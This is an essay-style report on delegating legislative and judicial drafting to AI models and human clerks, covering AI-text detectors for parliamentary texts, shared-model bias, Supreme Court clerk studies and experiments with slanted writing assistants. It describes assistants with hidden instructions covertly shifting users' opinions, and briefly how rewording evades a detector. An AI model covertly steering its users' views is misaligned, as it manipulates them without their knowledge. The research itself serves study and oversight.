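A model costs so little to use that almost anyone can delegate almost any text to it. The Labour MP Mike Reader told PoliticsHome that he needs AI because he receives more than 500 emails a week, and that many MPs use tools such as ChatGPT every day for letters and speeches. In Porto Alegre, Brazil, the council member Ramiro Rosário had ChatGPT draft an ordinance on replacing water meters, which the council passed unanimously in 2023. Schneier on Security's *AI-Generated Law* calls this the first known case of AI writing an enacted law. It supports Rosário's use of AI but argues that he should have told his colleagues before they voted. The New Statesman (2026) reports that a model's wording has since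 entered an act of the British parliament, and that the people responsible decided not to publicise it.

Much of this is a gain. Someone writing to a tax office in a second language can now get help that only wealthy people used to have, and an MP with two researchers can compete with a minister who has a department. Anyone who thinks it was acceptable for Hamilton to help Washington should find it hard to object to a town councillor using ChatGPT.

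But the time or money spent on a personal letter also used to show that the sender cared, which is partly why Vanderbilt's students were so offended by an AI-written message of condolence. The time and money that writing took also limited how much text anyone could send, which benefited the people who had to read it.

Written questions in the House of Commons may be an example. MPs can send ministers questions that departments must answer in writing. According to the Hansard Society's *Written Parliamentary Questions* (2026), MPs submitted an average of 296 per sitting day between 2010 and 2024, and 604 in the second half of 2025. Radio Royal's *Number of written questions to government departments doubles in a year* gives the total for 2025 as 90,331, up from 49,125 the year before. The Spectator's *Parliament’s artificial scrutiny* (2026) reported that Commons clerks blamed AI for the increase.

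It is hard to know how much of the increase AI caused. The Hansard Society lists AI as one of seven possible causes, including larger staffs, a simpler online system for submitting questions, and websites that compare how active MPs are, and considers none of them easy to quantify. Sir Alan Campbell, the Leader of the House, suggested more in the House of Commons Procedure Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) of 24 June. He said that some 80% of MPs have been in the House for less than six years and that opposition parties have always used questions to tire ministers out. He also described "a bit of a questions arms race", in which MPs believe that asking more makes them better at the job. An MP who submits three careful questions then looks idle beside a colleague who submits twenty, which is the kind of competition Kulveit and colleagues had in mind.

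Whatever caused it, the volume of questions has weakened the checks on them. Farrah Bhatti, the clerk in charge of the office that handles the questions, told the House of Commons Procedure Committee on 10 June (*Oral evidence*, 2026) that only an MP may initiate one, though staff may draft and submit it. The clerks "take it on trust" that the MP did initiate it. Her colleague Nick Beech said that they used to query 25% of questions with MPs and now query 6%. The rules have not changed, but there are too many questions for the clerks to query them at the old rate. The clerks have also begun using AI to find duplicates. On one day an MP submitted sixteen questions, seven of which repeated the MP's own from the previous weeks or months, and an MP who had personally thought of each question would probably have noticed the repetition.

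### How much political text models draft

The most detailed figures come from *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues, 2026). The researchers built one AI detector for Swedish and one for English. The Swedish texts were motions, in which members of parliament make proposals. The paper also calls the British texts motions, but they were written statements, which ministers use to announce decisions or report on events. The British results therefore mainly concern ministers and the civil servants who write for them, although the press reported them as findings about MPs.

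For each language the researchers took 1,400 texts from 2014 to 2020, before chatbots were widely available. They had a Google model summarise each text and then, in a new session, write a full text from the summary, much as a politician might start from a few key points. An OpenAI model wrote half of the AI versions in the English training set. They then trained the detectors to tell the human texts from the AI ones.

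The detectors give each word and pair of words a weight, which starts at (a − h)/(a + h), where a is how often it occurs in the AI texts and h is how often it occurs in the human ones. A word that occurs 30 times in the AI texts and 10 times in the human ones starts with a weight of 0.5. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce mistakes. A detector adds up the weights of the words and pairs in a text, plus a constant, and labels the text as AI if the total is zero or more. For instance, "United Kingdom" counts towards AI and "UK" towards a human.

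Changing a few words does not easily evade the detector. Replacing several words in one AI passage with synonyms lowered its score from 13.6 to 2.9, which still indicated AI. Google's Gemini could rewrite the passage to score just below zero, but only by making it much shorter.

On paragraphs not used in training, the detectors were 95.0% accurate in English and 97.2% in Swedish. They wrongly flagged 6.2% of the human paragraphs in English and 4.3% in Swedish. They were much more reliable on whole texts. Among British texts from 2021 and Swedish texts from the 2021–22 session, all written before ChatGPT, each detector flagged only one.

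The researchers then ran the detectors on 4,209 British and 13,565 Swedish texts from 2021 to April 2026. They classified each text as a whole and paragraph by paragraph, counting only the paragraphs that the detector classified with high confidence.

| UK, by year | Whole text flagged | At least one paragraph flagged | Sweden, by session | Whole text flagged | At least one paragraph flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
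| 2021 | 0.1% | 2.4% | | | |
| 2022 | 0.1% | 3.5% | 2021–22 | 0.03% | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 0.1% | 4.4% | 2022–23 | 0.1% | 1.7% |
| 2024 | 0.3% | 6.1% | 2023–24 | 1.9% | 4.1% |
| 2025 | 0.2% | 8.1% | 2024–25 | 4.7% | 8.0% |
| 2026, to April | 2.1% | 15.5% | 2025–26, to April | 6.5% | 9.4% |

None of the texts disclosed the use of AI. The researchers searched for the names of chatbots and for terms such as "language model", and read every text that contained one.

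Their universities' announcements need some correction because the counts include false alarms. Edinburgh Napier University's *Calls for greater transparency* (2026) reports that 243 of about 4,200 British texts contained AI-assisted writing, and that the share rose from 3.5% in 2022 to about 15% in 2026. Holyrood's *AI use is on the up by MPs* (2026) concluded that use had quadrupled in four years. But ChatGPT was released at the end of November 2022, so nearly all the texts flagged that year must be false alarms, as must those from 2021. Subtracting the 2021 rate gives a British figure of about 13% for 2026, up from roughly zero. The rise is still clear, but the total of 243 is too high and the 2026 figure covers only four months.

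Chalmers University of Technology's *MPs are using AI to help write parliamentary motions* reports that detectors flagged around 300 Swedish motions in the latest session as AI-assisted, perhaps 30 of them wrongly. The real number could also be higher, since detectors can miss AI text that someone has rewritten.

Guidelines from the Inter-Parliamentary Union advise parliaments to label AI-assisted documents, but they are not binding. Holyrood points out that the British government's AI guidance, which tells officials to be open about AI, does not cover MPs. It does cover the civil servants who draft ministers' statements, so their lack of disclosure is harder to excuse. Sweden had no binding rule on disclosure until European rules took effect on 2 August 2026, after the texts in the study were written. Those rules make an exception for text that AI has only edited.

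Figures for speeches are rougher. In September 2026 *The Economist* reported that AI-written speeches were spreading through parliaments. Allen quotes an MP from the article whose speeches a detector had flagged. The MP denied using AI, but said that he and his assistant had "a bit of a running joke" about how much his style resembled it. Allen then tested speeches from the Welsh parliament with Pangram, a commercial detector. It flagged none of 300 extracts from before ChatGPT and 43 of 300 later ones. The share flagged was 1% in 2024–25, 15% in early 2026 and 27% after that year's election. The flagged extracts included ministers' prepared answers and speeches from all the major parties. Allen warns that his samples were not meant to represent all debate, and that he could test only English, although members also speak Welsh.

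Others have looked for telltale words. Reader's office plays "ChatGPT Bingo" and listens for speeches that begin with "I rise to speak". PoliticsHome found 601 uses of the phrase in the British parliament in roughly the first eight months of 2025, against 227 in the same period of 2023, though new MPs may have copied it from one another. *How does congressmember use AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, searched ten years of speeches to the US Congress for words that AI overuses. The words became more common, but the writer says this cannot prove that AI use increased.

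### What a detector cannot show

Detectors examine wording, so they can provide some evidence of who drafted a text but almost none of who decided its content. One MP might write two pages of argument and have a model tidy them up, while another might ask a model what to think about a bill and put the answer in her own words. A detector is likely to flag the first MP's text and pass the second's, although the first MP decided what to say and the second delegated that decision. It would also pass every article that DesignWrite's human writers produced.

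Suvanto and colleagues acknowledge that many texts will mix human and AI writing and that a yes-or-no label cannot measure how much a model contributed. Their training data limits the conclusion further. Every AI text in it was generated from a summary of something a politician had already issued, so the detectors learned to recognise AI texts whose main points came from a person. A flagged motion could easily come from a member who knew exactly what to propose but disliked writing.

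Nobody has comparable figures for older kinds of delegation either. The study counts a motion that a party researcher or lobbyist drafted in 2015 as human-written. The rise in flagged texts therefore shows that models are taking over drafting, but not whether politicians do less of it themselves. Allen proposes that each member of the Welsh parliament state publicly, alongside the register of interests, whether their office uses AI for research, editing or speechwriting. Such statements would depend on honesty, but they could at least distinguish members who use a model to check grammar from those who use it to write speeches.

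### One drafter for many signers

The last difference is visible only across many signers. Signers used to have different drafters, each with their own habits and opinions, but now many use the same few models.

Suppose that 1,000 politicians each have a drafter who pushes their texts slightly for or against some policy, such as a tax on data centres. Each push has a score, positive if it favours the tax and negative if it opposes it, and across possible drafters the scores have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ. If the drafters' leanings are independent, most of them cancel out, and the average push has a standard deviation of σ/√1000, or about σ/32. If all 1,000 politicians use the same drafter, every text gets the same push, so the standard deviation of the average stays at σ.

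If σ is 10 points, the average text would typically be off by about 0.3 points with separate drafters and 10 points with a shared one. No politician would notice a change, because any single text is as likely to lean by a given amount in either case. Comparing one signer with one ghostwriter, as Hurshman and colleagues do with Smith and Jones, therefore cannot reveal the larger error in the average.

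A shared drafter matters even if most politicians don't use it. If 150 of the 1,000 politicians use one model and the rest have independent drafters, the spread of the average is about 0.15σ, almost five times what it would be with no sharing. Competition between developers reduces the spread less than one might hope. Five independent models with 200 users each would give σ/√5, or about 0.45σ, and models from different companies are not fully independent.

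Kulveit and colleagues give an example of how models come to resemble one another. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed an unstable, sometimes hostile personality that called itself Sydney. Conversations that people posted and articles by journalists then entered the training data of later models. Other models, including one from Meta, can now imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting. A political leaning could spread in the same way if one model's text becomes training material for the next.

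The calculation exaggerates the change because human drafters were never independent. Speechwriters often attend the same universities, read the same newspapers and follow their party's line. If the correlation between any two drafters' leanings is ρ, the spread of the average of N texts is σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N). With ρ at only 0.1 and 1,000 drafters, the spread is about 0.32σ, so moving everyone to one model would multiply it by about three, not 32. Nobody has measured ρ for speechwriters, and the result depends heavily on it.

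A model also follows its users' instructions, so a Conservative office and a Labour office that use the same model will get opposing speeches on the tax if they ask for them. The shared leaning affects what the signer has not specified, such as the order of the arguments or which risks the text mentions. It matters only if signers leave it in, though experiments in which people write with a slanted model suggest that many do.

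A company can also set the leaning. Nobody could change the opinions of 1,000 speechwriters overnight, but a developer can do something like it by updating a model. The *New Statesman* calls this a matter of sovereignty for Britain, whose officials and MPs rely on models from American and Chinese companies. Suvanto and colleagues cite research that found political bias in freely available models, and warn that views contradicting those of a politician's own party might slip into a model's drafts. A shared drafter is more dangerous if its leaning goes unnoticed, but it is also easier to inspect, because researchers can put thousands of test questions to one model and publish the results, which they could never do with every speechwriter in the country.

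Different people were signing text from the same drafter long before language models existed. American lobbying groups and companies write model bills, which state legislators introduce as their own, sometimes changing little more than the name of the state. In 2019 *USA Today*, the *Arizona Republic* and the Center for Public Integrity reported that legislators had introduced at least 10,000 bills copied almost entirely from model bills over eight years, and that more than 2,100 had become law. One model bill, the Asbestos Transparency Act, sounded as if it protected people exposed to asbestos but made it harder for them to win compensation.

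Legislators shared drafters through model bills long before AI, and the practice caused harm. The groups that wrote those bills also had a stronger interest in them than a chatbot's developer is likely to have in most bills. But each group wrote only on the subjects it cared about, opposing groups wrote their own bills, and a legislator who accepted a lobbyist's draft generally knew who had supplied it. An AI model can draft on any subject, for all sides, with no sponsor's name attached.

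Reporters traced the copied bills by using software to find the same wording in different states. A thousand offices that ask one model for a bill will get a thousand differently worded texts, and a search for matching passages would miss any leaning the texts shared.

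## Do drafters change what the signer decides?

The best evidence on how often a human drafter's slant gets past the signer comes from the US Supreme Court, where the justices' votes are public and most of the law clerks who draft for them leave after a year.

### Clerks' politics and justices' votes

Each associate justice can hire four law clerks, and the chief justice can hire five. Besides drafting opinions, clerks recommend which cases the Court should hear, write memos that prepare the justice for oral argument and discuss the cases with the justice. In a 1957 magazine article, William Rehnquist, a former clerk who later became chief justice, warned that clerks, most of whom were liberal, might unconsciously slant their memos on which cases to take. But he dismissed the idea that a justice would knowingly abandon his own view of a case because "a stripling clerk just graduated from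 law school" told him to.

Peppers and Zorn (2008), in *Law Clerk Influence on Supreme Court Decision Making*, ran the first statistical test of whether law clerks affect how justices vote. They mailed a survey to about 1,000 former clerks, asking which party had been closer to their own politics during the clerkship. Of the 532 who named one, 397 chose the Democrats and 135 the Republicans. Peppers and Zorn estimated the politics of the other clerks from details such as their gender, their law school and the justice they worked for, then compared the politics of each justice's clerks with the justice's votes from 1953 to 2005. For a justice in the middle of the ideological range, replacing an all-Republican set of clerks with an all-Democratic one raised the estimated chance of a liberal vote from 0.39 to 0.52. Replacing the most conservative justice with the most liberal raised that chance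 from 0.34 to 0.62, so the clerks seemed to matter nearly half as much as the justice.

Justices choose clerks who agree with them, which makes it hard to tell whether clerks influence their votes. In the same survey, a typical clerk had a 51% chance of being a Republican when working for the most conservative justices and a 12% chance when working for the most liberal. Peppers and Zorn allowed for each justice's ideology, but their main measure of it was fixed at the time of appointment. A justice who later drifts to the left will hire more liberal clerks and also cast more liberal votes, and the clerks will appear to have caused the votes. Peppers and Zorn knew this and tried other measures. The effect usually remained but was smaller, in one version by about half, and they wrote that their findings did not support any particular causal account.

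*Legal Rasputins* (Bonica, Chilton and colleagues, 2019) avoids much of this problem by using the timing of clerk hiring. Justices choose clerks ten months before they start work, on average, according to the paper's survey of former clerks. The clerks who arrive in a given summer therefore suit the justice's views at the time of hiring. If those views then change unexpectedly, the justice cannot have picked the clerks to match the change.

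To measure clerks' politics, Bonica and colleagues looked for 1,599 of them in records of American political donations and found 72%. They placed each donor on a scale from liberal to conservative according to the candidates the donor had supported. The average clerk scored −0.50, a little to the right of Bill Clinton at −0.68. They then took 66,209 votes that justices cast between 1960 and 2009 and compared the changes from one term to the next:

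change in conservative share of votes = β × change in clerks' average score + everything else

The calculation also allowed for each justice's steady drift and for events that affected the whole Court. Each one-point conservative shift in a justice's clerks was associated with about one extra conservative vote in every hundred (β = 0.010). The gap between a justice's most liberal and most conservative sets of clerks averaged 1.96 points, which corresponds to about two extra conservative votes in every hundred. Since justices voted conservatively about 47% of the time, that is a relative increase of roughly 4%.

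The effect was much larger in important cases. Bonica and colleagues put it at 17% in cases that made the front page of the *New York Times*, 22% in cases that experts classed as legally major, and 12% in cases that divided the justices. Outside the major cases it was close to zero. They also found no detectable relationship between a justice's votes and the politics of clerks from the two terms before and the two terms after, which suggests that the clerks themselves made the difference, not a slow change in the justice.

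The donation records are an imperfect measure of clerks' politics. Few clerks gave money before their clerkships, so the scores mostly reflect later gifts, and 28% of clerks never gave. Such gaps tend to make an effect look smaller, and a simulation suggested that the true effect could be twice as large as estimated. But when the researchers predicted clerks' politics only from facts settled before the clerkship, such as law school and gender, the estimate was similar in size and too imprecise to rule out zero.

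Bonica and colleagues think that clerks persuade justices rather than decide for them. Justices who were delegating decisions would presumably do so in dull cases, but clerks had no measurable effect on those. The pattern also held when the researchers left out unanimous cases, so obvious answers in minor cases don't fully explain it. If they are right, Rehnquist was wrong to think that justices do not listen to clerks on important cases, but the justices still decide.

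### Does the drafting itself matter?

Clerks normally draft opinions after the justices have voted, so most of their influence on votes must come from memos and conversation. To find out whether drafting adds to that influence, researchers need to know which justices leave the writing to their clerks, and chambers keep that largely secret.

Rosenthal and Yoon (2011), in *Judicial Ghostwriting*, looked for signs of clerks' drafting in the justices' prose. They reasoned that opinions should vary more in style when a changing group of clerks writes them than when one person does. They counted 63 common words, such as "the", "which" and "also", whose frequency depends more on the writer's habits than on the subject. If "which" makes up 0.5% of everything a justice has published for the Court, a 4,000-word opinion should contain about 20 of them. An opinion with 32 adds (32 − 20)² / 20, or 7.2,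 to the justice's total. They summed these figures over all 63 words and all of the justice's majority opinions, then divided by 63 × (K − 1), where K is the number of opinions. A justice whose opinions differed only by chance would score about 1.

No justice scored that low. Oliver Wendell Holmes, who wrote in longhand and gave his clerks minor tasks, came closest with 1.78. The highest scores were Sandra Day O'Connor's 3.85 and Anthony Kennedy's 3.73. The Court's overall score rose from 2.66 in the 1910s to 3.59 in John Roberts's first years as Chief Justice. As a check, Rosenthal and Yoon scored two appeals judges known for writing their own opinions, Richard Posner and Frank Easterbrook. They scored 2.60 and 2.42, lower than every justice then on the Court.

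Rosenthal and Yoon acknowledge that the scores cannot prove that clerks did the writing, because some people's style varies and some clerks are good mimics. Thurgood Marshall, who had a reputation for relying on clerks, scored an unremarkable 3.33. Like software that detects AI text, the method also cannot show who decided the outcome of a case.

Bonica and colleagues used these scores and historical information about which justices had clerks write first drafts to test whether clerks had more effect on justices who delegated more of the writing. Both estimates pointed that way but were too uncertain to count as evidence. The study therefore shows that clerks influence justices' votes, but not that they do so through drafting.

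At least one draft did change a result. Before he became a judge, Posner clerked for Justice William Brennan, who had him draft the opinion in *Sanders v. United States* (1963). Bonica and colleagues recount that Posner apparently misunderstood his instructions and argued for the opposite of the outcome the justices had agreed on. Brennan and the others found the draft convincing and changed their votes. The decision was still theirs, but they would have decided the other way if Posner had understood his instructions.

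Vote counts also leave out much of what drafting can change. A clerk may make a ruling broader or narrower without affecting who wins, and later courts follow an opinion's reasoning as well as its result.

### "Tear down this wall" and "axis of evil"

For speechwriting, we have only drafts and the memories of people who were there, not comparable data. The drafting of two of the best-known lines in modern presidential speeches is fairly well documented.

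In the spring of 1987 Peter Robinson, one of Ronald Reagan's speechwriters, went to West Berlin to prepare a speech Reagan would give beside the Berlin Wall. By Robinson's account, the senior American diplomat there advised against a challenge over the Wall because Berliners had got used to it. When Robinson asked some Berliners at a dinner party, they told him they had not. His hostess said that if the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev was serious about reform, he could prove it by getting rid of the Wall.

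Robinson put the idea into his draft, and Reagan told the speechwriters that he particularly wanted to say it. The State Department and the National Security Council spent about three weeks trying to remove it and sent in seven alternative drafts, by Robinson's count. The secretary of state, George Shultz, and the deputy national security adviser, Colin Powell, objected. An aide took the dispute to Reagan, who asked whether the president got to decide. The aide said yes, and Reagan kept the line.

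Reagan made this decision himself. He noticed the passage, heard the objections and overruled them. The opinion was not new to him, since he had publicly called on those responsible for the Wall to dismantle it the summer before. Robinson gave him a sentence that most of the government would have kept out of the speech. If the diplomats had written the first draft, Reagan might never have had to choose. Anthony Dolan, the chief speechwriter, later wrote that Reagan had proposed the line himself before Robinson drafted it. Robinson remembered it differently, but if Dolan was right, Robinson had even less influence on the decision.

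Several people shaped the phrase "axis of evil" in George W. Bush's State of the Union address of January 2002. His chief speechwriter, Michael Gerson, had asked a colleague, David Frum, to set out the best case for going after Iraq. Frum's memoir *The Right Man* (2003) describes how he compared America's enemies with the Axis powers and wrote of an "axis of hatred". Gerson changed "hatred" to "evil", which suited the religious language Bush had been using since the attacks of 11 September. According to Bob Woodward's *Plan of Attack* (2004), the national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, and her deputy, Stephen Hadley, wanted to name other countries so that the speech would not single out Iraq. They settled on North Korea and Iran. Hadley then had doubts about including Iran, but Bush wanted it in.

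Bush had already asked for plans for a war with Iraq, so that policy did not come from the people who drafted his "axis of evil" speech. He also knew which countries the speech listed and approved the list. But the idea that Iraq, Iran and North Korea belonged together seems to have come largely from the wording. Iraq and Iran had fought each other for most of the 1980s, and the word "axis" required more than one country. American diplomats had been talking quietly with Iranian officials about Afghanistan, and one of the diplomats, Ryan Crocker, later blamed the phrase for ending those talks. Bush decided to use the phrase, but it is much less clear that anyone decided to accept the loss of the talks.

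Most of these accounts come from people with a reason to claim credit. Another of Bush's speechwriters, Matthew Scully, published an article in 2007 accusing Gerson of taking credit for colleagues' work. People also remember these lines because presidents kept them. Presidents cut plenty of speechwriters' ideas, and most of those never appear in memoirs, so the two cases show that a drafter can influence a president's words but not how often that happens.

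### Experiments with writing assistants

Researchers can study AI drafters more directly, by giving some people a slanted assistant and others none. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others had an assistant, running on OpenAI's GPT-3, that offered to continue the text whenever they paused. Hidden instructions made it argue for social media with half of these participants and against it with the other half. Participants could accept a suggestion word by word, ask for another or ignore it.

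Independent judges then labelled every sentence. Compared with participants who wrote alone, those with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely to argue that social media is good, and those with the critical one were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. The slant was strongest among people who wrote quickly, but it remained among those who spent four to six minutes on the task, so laziness explains only part of it. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestion, and only 11.5% came entirely from the model.

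Their opinions also shifted, but less. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. The favourable assistant shifted answers by 0.22 of a standard deviation and the critical one by 0.19, which researchers usually class as small effects.

Few participants noticed. Only 10% of those who already agreed with the assistant thought its suggestions were unbalanced. Of those who disagreed, 30% thought so, but more than half still called the suggestions balanced and reasonable. Only about a third of those who agreed with the assistant, and a fifth of those who disagreed, thought it had affected their argument.

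Jakesch and colleagues did not record participants' opinions before the task. They relied on random assignment to make the groups comparable, which is sound but cannot show which individuals changed their minds. They also picked a subject on which they expected few people to have entrenched views, and used a strongly one-sided assistant.

Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, including Mor Naaman from the earlier team, dealt with several of these weaknesses in a paper that *Science Advances* published in March 2026. They ran two preregistered experiments with 2,582 participants. PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* describes the second, which had 1,097 participants, used the newer model GPT-4 and covered four political issues. The researchers had asked for participants' opinions weeks earlier. People who wrote without the assistant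 had not changed their views since then, while those who used it had moved towards its position.

Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reports that biased suggestions shifted people's opinions by about half a point on a scale from one to five, or an eighth of its range. It also reports that opinions shifted even when people did not accept the suggested text. The half-point figure comes from a brief news summary, so it is only a rough guide.

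The researchers also showed participants similar suggestions as ordinary text. These had a weaker effect than the assistant, according to the abstract in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources*, which suggests that the assistant did more than supply arguments people had not thought of. Warnings about the bias made no difference, whether participants saw them before or after writing. "Nothing helped," Naaman told Scientific American. Most participants were unaware of both the bias and its influence.

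*Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of how people work with an opinionated autocomplete system, offers a possible explanation. Participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but they were choosing from ideas the assistant had offered. Someone with mixed feelings about the death penalty can honestly agree with each of five arguments against it and never think of the arguments in favour. The study did not set out to prove cause and effect, but a process like this would explain why people do not feel influenced, because they believe every sentence they keep.

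An assistant can also change what readers think a writer believes. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) reports five studies in which 2,939 people wrote paragraphs of political opinion with and without help from one of three leading models. Another 11,091 people rated the paragraphs without knowing which were written with AI help. The help systematically changed how readers saw the writers and their opinions. This could matter for a politician even if the assistant doesn't change the politician's own views, because voters hold politicians to what they seem to have said.

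### Clerks and writing assistants compared

The slanted assistant in the 2023 experiment moved the share of participants who thought well of social media by ten percentage points within minutes. Having their most conservative clerks rather than their most liberal ones moved justices' votes by two points over a year. The two figures can't be compared directly as measures of persuasiveness, because the participants were giving an opinion that committed them to nothing, on a subject many of them had probably not thought about much. A justice has usually spent decades on the law, must defend the vote to eight colleagues and will have to live with it as precedent.

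The clerk studies suggest that drafters can influence even serious decisions, because clerks had their largest effects in the most serious cases. In front-page cases the effect was 17 per cent more conservative votes, or nearly eight more in every hundred cast, which is not far from the ten points in the experiment. Justices were perhaps most open to argument where the law was least settled, and many of the questions that ministers and executives face are similarly unsettled.

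The signers also had very different degrees of control over who helped them. Justices choose their clerks and can use that choice to manage the clerks' influence. Justice Antonin Scalia often deliberately hired a liberal "counter-clerk", and Kennedy at times had conservative lawyers and judges screen his applicants. Participants in the experiments got whichever assistant the researchers gave them, and some got one that disagreed with them. Ordinary users are in between. They can choose a model, although an employer often chooses for them. Few choose one for its politics, and they cannot interview it as a justice interviews a clerk.

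However, ordinary models are probably much less one-sided than the assistants in the experiments, which had hidden instructions to favor a particular side. A milder slant should affect each signer less, but the effect would not average out across signers who use the same model.

Awareness of the drafter's leanings may be the more important difference. A justice who hires a counter-clerk knows what to expect and can discount it, while most people in the experiments thought the assistant was fair. Yet clerks still influenced justices who knew their politics, and assistants still influenced people who had been warned. A justice can also argue with the clerk, ask another clerk for the opposite case, or check whether the memo left something out. Participants in the experiments received warnings but not an assistant arguing the other side, which might have worked better.

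A long relationship could strengthen or weaken a drafter's influence. Over a year, a clerk can gradually persuade a justice, but the justice can also learn what the clerk tends to exaggerate. The experiments cannot show whether an AI assistant's influence would grow over a year of daily use or fade as the user learned its habits.

Finally, the assistants in the experiments finished sentences for people who were writing their own text, whereas most drafters, including Hamilton, Sorensen and a chatbot asked for a speech, hand over a complete draft. Because interactive suggestions changed opinions more than text people only read, a minister who writes with autocomplete might change their beliefs more than one who receives a finished speech. The finished speech would still contain more of the drafter's choices, and the minister would be just as committed to them.

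### An experiment with real decisions

A better comparison would have the same officials decide similar cases with and without a model's draft. They could be planning officers or members of benefits tribunals or grant committees, who decide many such cases. Each official would read a file, record a provisional decision, and then be randomly given no draft, a colleague's draft or a model's draft. Whether a draft argued for approval or refusal would also be random. The official would edit and sign any draft and make the final decision. If officials reversed their provisional decisions more often after an opposing draft than after no draft, the drafts would have changed decisions. Comparing the two kinds of draft would show whether a model's effect differs from a colleague's.

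The mix-up in *Sanders* was an accidental version of this experiment, with a recorded decision, an opposing draft and a new vote, but it was one case. In *The role of law clerks in the U.S. supreme court's agenda-setting process*, Black and Boyd used Justice Harry Blackmun's private papers to try to separate his initial inclinations from his clerks' influence when he chose which cases the Court should hear.

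The experiment would have to be large. A common rule of thumb for comparing two groups is that each needs about 16 × p(1 − p) / δ² decisions, where p is the usual approval rate and δ is the change to detect. If p is 0.47, detecting a ten-point change takes about 400 decisions per group, but detecting a two-point change, the size of the average clerk effect, takes about 10,000. Comparing each official's own decisions across conditions would reduce these numbers somewhat, but a study of 50 ministers could still miss an effect as large as the one clerks have on the Supreme Court.

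It would also be wrong to give an official a deliberately slanted draft about a real person's benefits. Researchers could use closed cases, but officials might take less care when nothing depended on the answer. Researchers could instead study offices that are adopting models anyway. Some courts evidently are, given the AI errors in their orders. If an agency gave a model to half its offices six months before the rest, researchers could compare changes in the two groups' decisions over those months, much as Bonica and colleagues used the timing of clerks' arrival.

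## Do people judge a text they did not write?

A slanted draft does little harm if the signer reads it critically and changes it. Trying to explain a decision in writing may also reveal to the person who made it that it was a bad one. Signers who delegate the writing lose most of this second safeguard, so they depend heavily on reading the draft critically and changing it. Judges know the problem better than most signers, because they must give reasons for their decisions and often have someone else draft them.

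### Opinions that "won't write"

American judges sometimes say that an opinion "won't write" when a judge tries to write out the reasons for a vote and finds that they do not hold together. Judge Jerome Frank made a similar point about findings of fact in *United States v. Forness* (1942), writing that a judge may feel sure of what happened, but the impression often "gives way when it comes to expressing that impression on paper".

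A well-documented example is *Lee v. Weisman* (1992), about whether a state-run school could have a rabbi say prayers at a graduation ceremony. The Supreme Court justices first voted five to four to allow it, and Anthony Kennedy took on the majority opinion. He later told a colleague, Harry Blackmun, that his draft "looked quite wrong". He wrote the opinion the other way, and the school lost five to four.

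Kennedy may not have written the first draft himself, since Rosenthal and Yoon's style scores suggest that his clerks did much of his drafting. If a clerk wrote the version that looked wrong, Kennedy found the problem by reading it. Brennan and his colleagues also changed their votes after reading Posner's mistaken draft in *Sanders*. A signer who reads with an open mind may therefore be able to test a decision by reading the full argument for it, even if someone else wrote it.

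Language models weaken the test in another way. A clerk who can't make the argument work will usually tell the judge, but a model will ordinarily produce a fluent justification for either outcome in seconds, so the judge gets no warning from the difficulty of the writing. A judge could ask a model for the best opinion on each side and compare them, which few judges ever had the staff to do, but only a judge willing to change their vote would do so.

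### Findings drafted by the winning side

An American federal judge who tries a case without a jury must set out findings of fact and legal conclusions. Some judges have saved time by asking the winning side's lawyers to draft them. In *United States v. El Paso Natural Gas* (1964), the trial judge announced that the defendants had won and told their lawyers to prepare the findings. They submitted 130 findings, and he adopted them all.

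The Supreme Court disapproved of the judge signing findings that a lawyer had drafted. It quoted Judge J. Skelly Wright's advice to new judges to avoid "simply signing what some lawyer puts under your nose". Lawyers state their own side's case as strongly as they can, so an appeal court cannot learn from their draft why the judge decided as he did. But the Court also said the findings were formally the judge's and would stand if the evidence supported them.

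*Anderson v. Bessemer City* (1985) made this the settled rule. Phyllis Anderson, a schoolteacher, applied to run the recreation programme in Bessemer City, North Carolina. The four men on the selection committee chose a 24-year-old man just out of college, and the only woman voted for Anderson. The trial judge wrote a short memorandum finding sex discrimination and asked Anderson's lawyers to expand it into full findings. He let the city object in detail, then issued findings that differed considerably from the lawyers' version. The appeals court was suspicious of this procedure, examined the findings closely and reversed the decision.

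The Supreme Court restored the trial judge's decision. It repeated the old criticism and added that lawyers who already know they have won may be tempted to exaggerate. But it held that findings a judge adopts word for word are the judge's own, and that an appeals court may overturn them only if they are clearly wrong. If the judge's account of the evidence is plausible, the appeals court must accept it, even if it would have weighed the evidence differently.

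There are practical reasons to tolerate a practice that the Court keeps criticising. The trial judge heard the witnesses, and an appeals court can compare the findings with the evidence without knowing who wrote them. Sending a case back puts the winner through another hearing over a fault that may not have affected the result. In Anderson's case there was also good evidence that the judge had thought for himself, since he wrote his memorandum before the lawyers wrote their draft and changed the draft afterwards. But the rule as the Court stated it would equally protect a judge who had done neither.

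The federal appeals court in Philadelphia refused to extend this tolerance to whole opinions in *Bright v. Westmoreland County* (2004). John Bright had sued over the murder of his eight-year-old daughter by a convicted offender under the county's supervision. The trial judge dismissed the case in an opinion he had taken almost word for word from the defendants' lawyers. The appeals court sent the case back. It held that an opinion shows the parties that the judge "actively wrestled with their claims and arguments", and it found no evidence that this judge had. Bright lost again, and the same court upheld that result in 2006.

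In *Jefferson v. Upton* (2010), the Supreme Court declined to say that *Anderson* protects every adopted text. A Georgia judge had privately asked the state's lawyers to draft a ruling against a death-row prisoner. He signed it unchanged, although it recounted evidence from someone who had never testified. The Court said it had never approved findings with "internal evidence suggesting that the judge may not have read them".

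Judges in some courts often adopt text drafted by others without editing it. *The Problem of Rubber Stamping in State Capital Habeas Proceedings* (Steiker, Marcus and Posel, 2018) examined 191 death-penalty cases from Harris County, Texas, and found that judges had adopted the prosecutors' proposed findings word for word in about 95% of them. The judges may well have agreed with the prosecutors in most of these cases, but they are unlikely to have agreed with every sentence.

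### Two orders withdrawn on one day

On 23 July 2025 two federal judges took down rulings that contained errors from AI tools their staff had used.

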